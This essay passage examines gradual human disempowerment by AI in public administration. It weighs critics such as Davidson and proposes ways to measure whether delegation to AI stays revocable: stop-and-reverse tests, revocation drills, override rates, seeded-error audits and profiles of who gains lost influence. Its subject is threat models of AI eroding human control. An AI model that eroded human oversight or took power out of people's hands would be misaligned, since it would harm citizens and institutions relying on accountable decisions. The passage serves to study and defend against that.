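Repeating these measures matters because the argument is about a trend. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a sequence in which human deliberation looks inefficient compared with AI, institutions delegate more, and people lose skills and eventually the ability to contest decisions. Each step is plausible, but one need not lead to the next. A researcher could track the cost of human review, the share of work delegated, staff performance without AI, and how often appeals succeed to see whether they change together.

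Critics doubt both the outcome and the mechanism of gradual disempowerment. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that leaders of states and companies will keep their power if AI systems reliably serve the people who control them. This would concentrate power in very few hands rather than take it from everyone. Davidson also thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, and that a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

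The first objection is strong, but it assumes that formal power will remain usable, and Sweden's monarchs became unable to use theirs. The politicians who replaced them were also people, so this history does not show that everyone could lose power at once. It is still a reason to profile the minister, the officer and the citizen separately. To respond in time, people would first have to notice the problem, which a record of formal rights would not reveal.

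Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out conflict and organised resistance. The SCHUFA ruling is a small example, since one woman's complaint led to limits on credit scoring throughout the EU. Measures of an institution should therefore include strikes, successful appeals, court cases and decisions to withdraw a system, so that they also record transfers of power from AI back to people.

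### Delegation that people can take back

A minister who leaves every benefit claim to an AI system has little influence on individual claims, but may still be able to end the arrangement. Sharma, McCain and colleagues, who studied conversations with Claude, also point out that deferring to AI is not in itself disempowering. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) refers to permanent disempowerment only when people have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic way to restore it.

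A practical test is whether the person who delegated a power can do all of the following:

- find out that something is wrong without relying only on the system's own reports
- order a change without needing the consent of the supplier or of anyone else who benefits from the arrangement
- stop actions already under way and reverse those that have taken effect
- get the work done in another way

Stopping an AI system and reversing its actions need separate tests. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), an analysis of incidents with AI agents, found that users who regained control generally did it from outside the system, for example through an administrator or a second device. It also notes that an action can be undone only if the designers preserved what is needed to reverse it. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which concerns agents that act in people's online accounts, adds that withdrawing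 permission should cancel the agent's login credentials and stop any pending automated actions. A stop button would therefore fail the test if it left 500 payment refusals in a queue.

The last condition is often the most expensive. Suppose 20 officers each decide 50 claims a day with AI and 10 without it. If the minister switches the AI off, output falls from 1,000 claims a day to 200, and the backlog grows by 800 a day. An office that can tolerate a backlog of 4,000 can manage without AI for only five working days. To do without it permanently, the office would need 100 officers, 80 more than it has. If hiring and training them takes a year, the minister can take the power back only after that year, and only by paying 80 more salaries.

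Reporting how long revocation would take and what it would cost is more useful than calling a delegation revocable or irrevocable. A yearly revocation drill in one office would show whether the process is taking longer. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that institutions have to maintain human capacity as part of the system, and the drill tests whether they have. If the drill fails, the power may be unusable for now, but people may still be able to rebuild the capacity they need. Only evidence that they could not would justify calling the loss permanent.

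The baseline should come from before the AI system was introduced. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes a mathematical index that compares a person's results with what the same person could originally have achieved without an adviser. Suppose an officer once decided 80 of 100 test claims correctly, now decides 90 correctly with AI, and would now decide only 65 correctly without it. The system adds 25 correct decisions relative to her present unaided performance, but only 10 relative to her original performance. She would be better off according to the index, which is fair as a measure of results, but the index would not show that her unaided performance has dropped by 15 points.

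### How the measurements can fail

Setting a target for the override rate can make it a misleading measure of human control. Suppose a manager thinks 3 percent is too low and orders the benefits officer to override at least 5 percent of recommendations. She then needs 200 more overrides in every 10,000 files. If the system is wrong in 500 files and her current overrides catch 110 of those errors, 390 remain among the 9,700 recommendations she accepts. Overriding 200 of these at random would correct about 8 errors and create about 192 new ones. The override rate would rise, but claimants would get worse decisions. Requiring a supervisor's approval for every override could instead make the rate misleadingly low.

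Staff who know a test is under way may check more carefully than usual. An office can tell them that tests run throughout the year without revealing which files are involved. Researchers should also compare how often staff override genuine recommendations before and during the test. If the rate rises from 3 to 6 percent, staff were more alert than usual during the test, and its results don't reflect their normal checking.

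The seeded errors can also change staff's trust in the system. *Discretion in the Loop* warns that people may rely less on a decision aid when it produces more false positives. Adding 100 errors to 1,000 files raises the system's error rate by about ten percentage points, whereas spreading them over 10,000 files raises it by about one. Spreading them out takes longer but interferes less with normal work. Researchers could also give different officers different numbers of altered files to see whether the number affects the result.

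Seeded errors can harm claimants. In the example, 78 people would have received a wrong decision if nobody had intervened. A second person with a list of the errors should check every affected file before a letter or payment goes out, and the decision should stay on hold if that check fails. Even a short delay may be serious for someone waiting for rent money, so closed or invented files are safer for urgent claims, though staff may take less care over them.

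The system's influence is hardest to detect in claims that never reach an officer. Suppose an office receives 10,000 claims, and the system approves 7,000 automatically and sends the other 3,000 to an officer with a recommendation. If the recommendation determines the outcome in 86 percent of those, or 2,580, the system decides 9,580 claims in total, about 96 percent. A study of the officer's files alone would miss the 7,000 automatic approvals. To measure the system's influence on them, the office could have officers decide a random sample of those claims without seeing a recommendation.

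Summaries create the same problem, but it is harder to see. If the system leaves a medical letter out of its summary, an officer may agree with its recommendation for good reasons, given what she has read. Researchers can give some officers the complete file and others the summary, both without a recommendation, and compare their decisions. A difference would show that the summary alone can influence the outcome.

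### Where the comparison with heads of state breaks down

A negative gap between formal and actual power can be desirable for a monarch but dangerous for a benefits officer. If a monarch signs every bill despite a written right to refuse, elected politicians are governing, as most people in a democracy expect. But a benefits officer who signs every recommendation is no longer providing a safeguard that the law may depend on.

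The two roles also differ in who is held responsible. In Denmark, the ministers who decide on acts of government answer for them, not the monarch. An officer in an AI-assisted institution may have to answer for a decision that the system effectively made. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns against creating a "moral crumple zone", in which people without meaningful control merely absorb liability. A profile of the role should therefore record both who takes the blame for a mistake and who could have prevented it.

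A president and a prime minister are rivals with their own supporters, and each can gain power from the other's mistakes. An AI system in a benefits office has no formal powers of its own. If a benefits officer loses influence, it may pass to the ministry that wrote the instructions, the supplier that trained the system or a manager who set a target for speed. In some cases nobody gains it, because no one understands why the system recommends what it does. To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers need profiles of the ministry, the supplier and the manager as well as the officer.

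Anticipation also works differently with an AI system. A chancellor avoids names that the president would reject, while an AI system can learn to recommend what officers would have chosen if its developers retrain it on past decisions. Overrides then become rarer, although the officers' earlier judgements still shape the results. Researchers can look for this effect by comparing the system's recommendations on the same test files before and after retraining. But the earlier judgements may come from officers who have since left, in which case the current officers have inherited their predecessors' choices.
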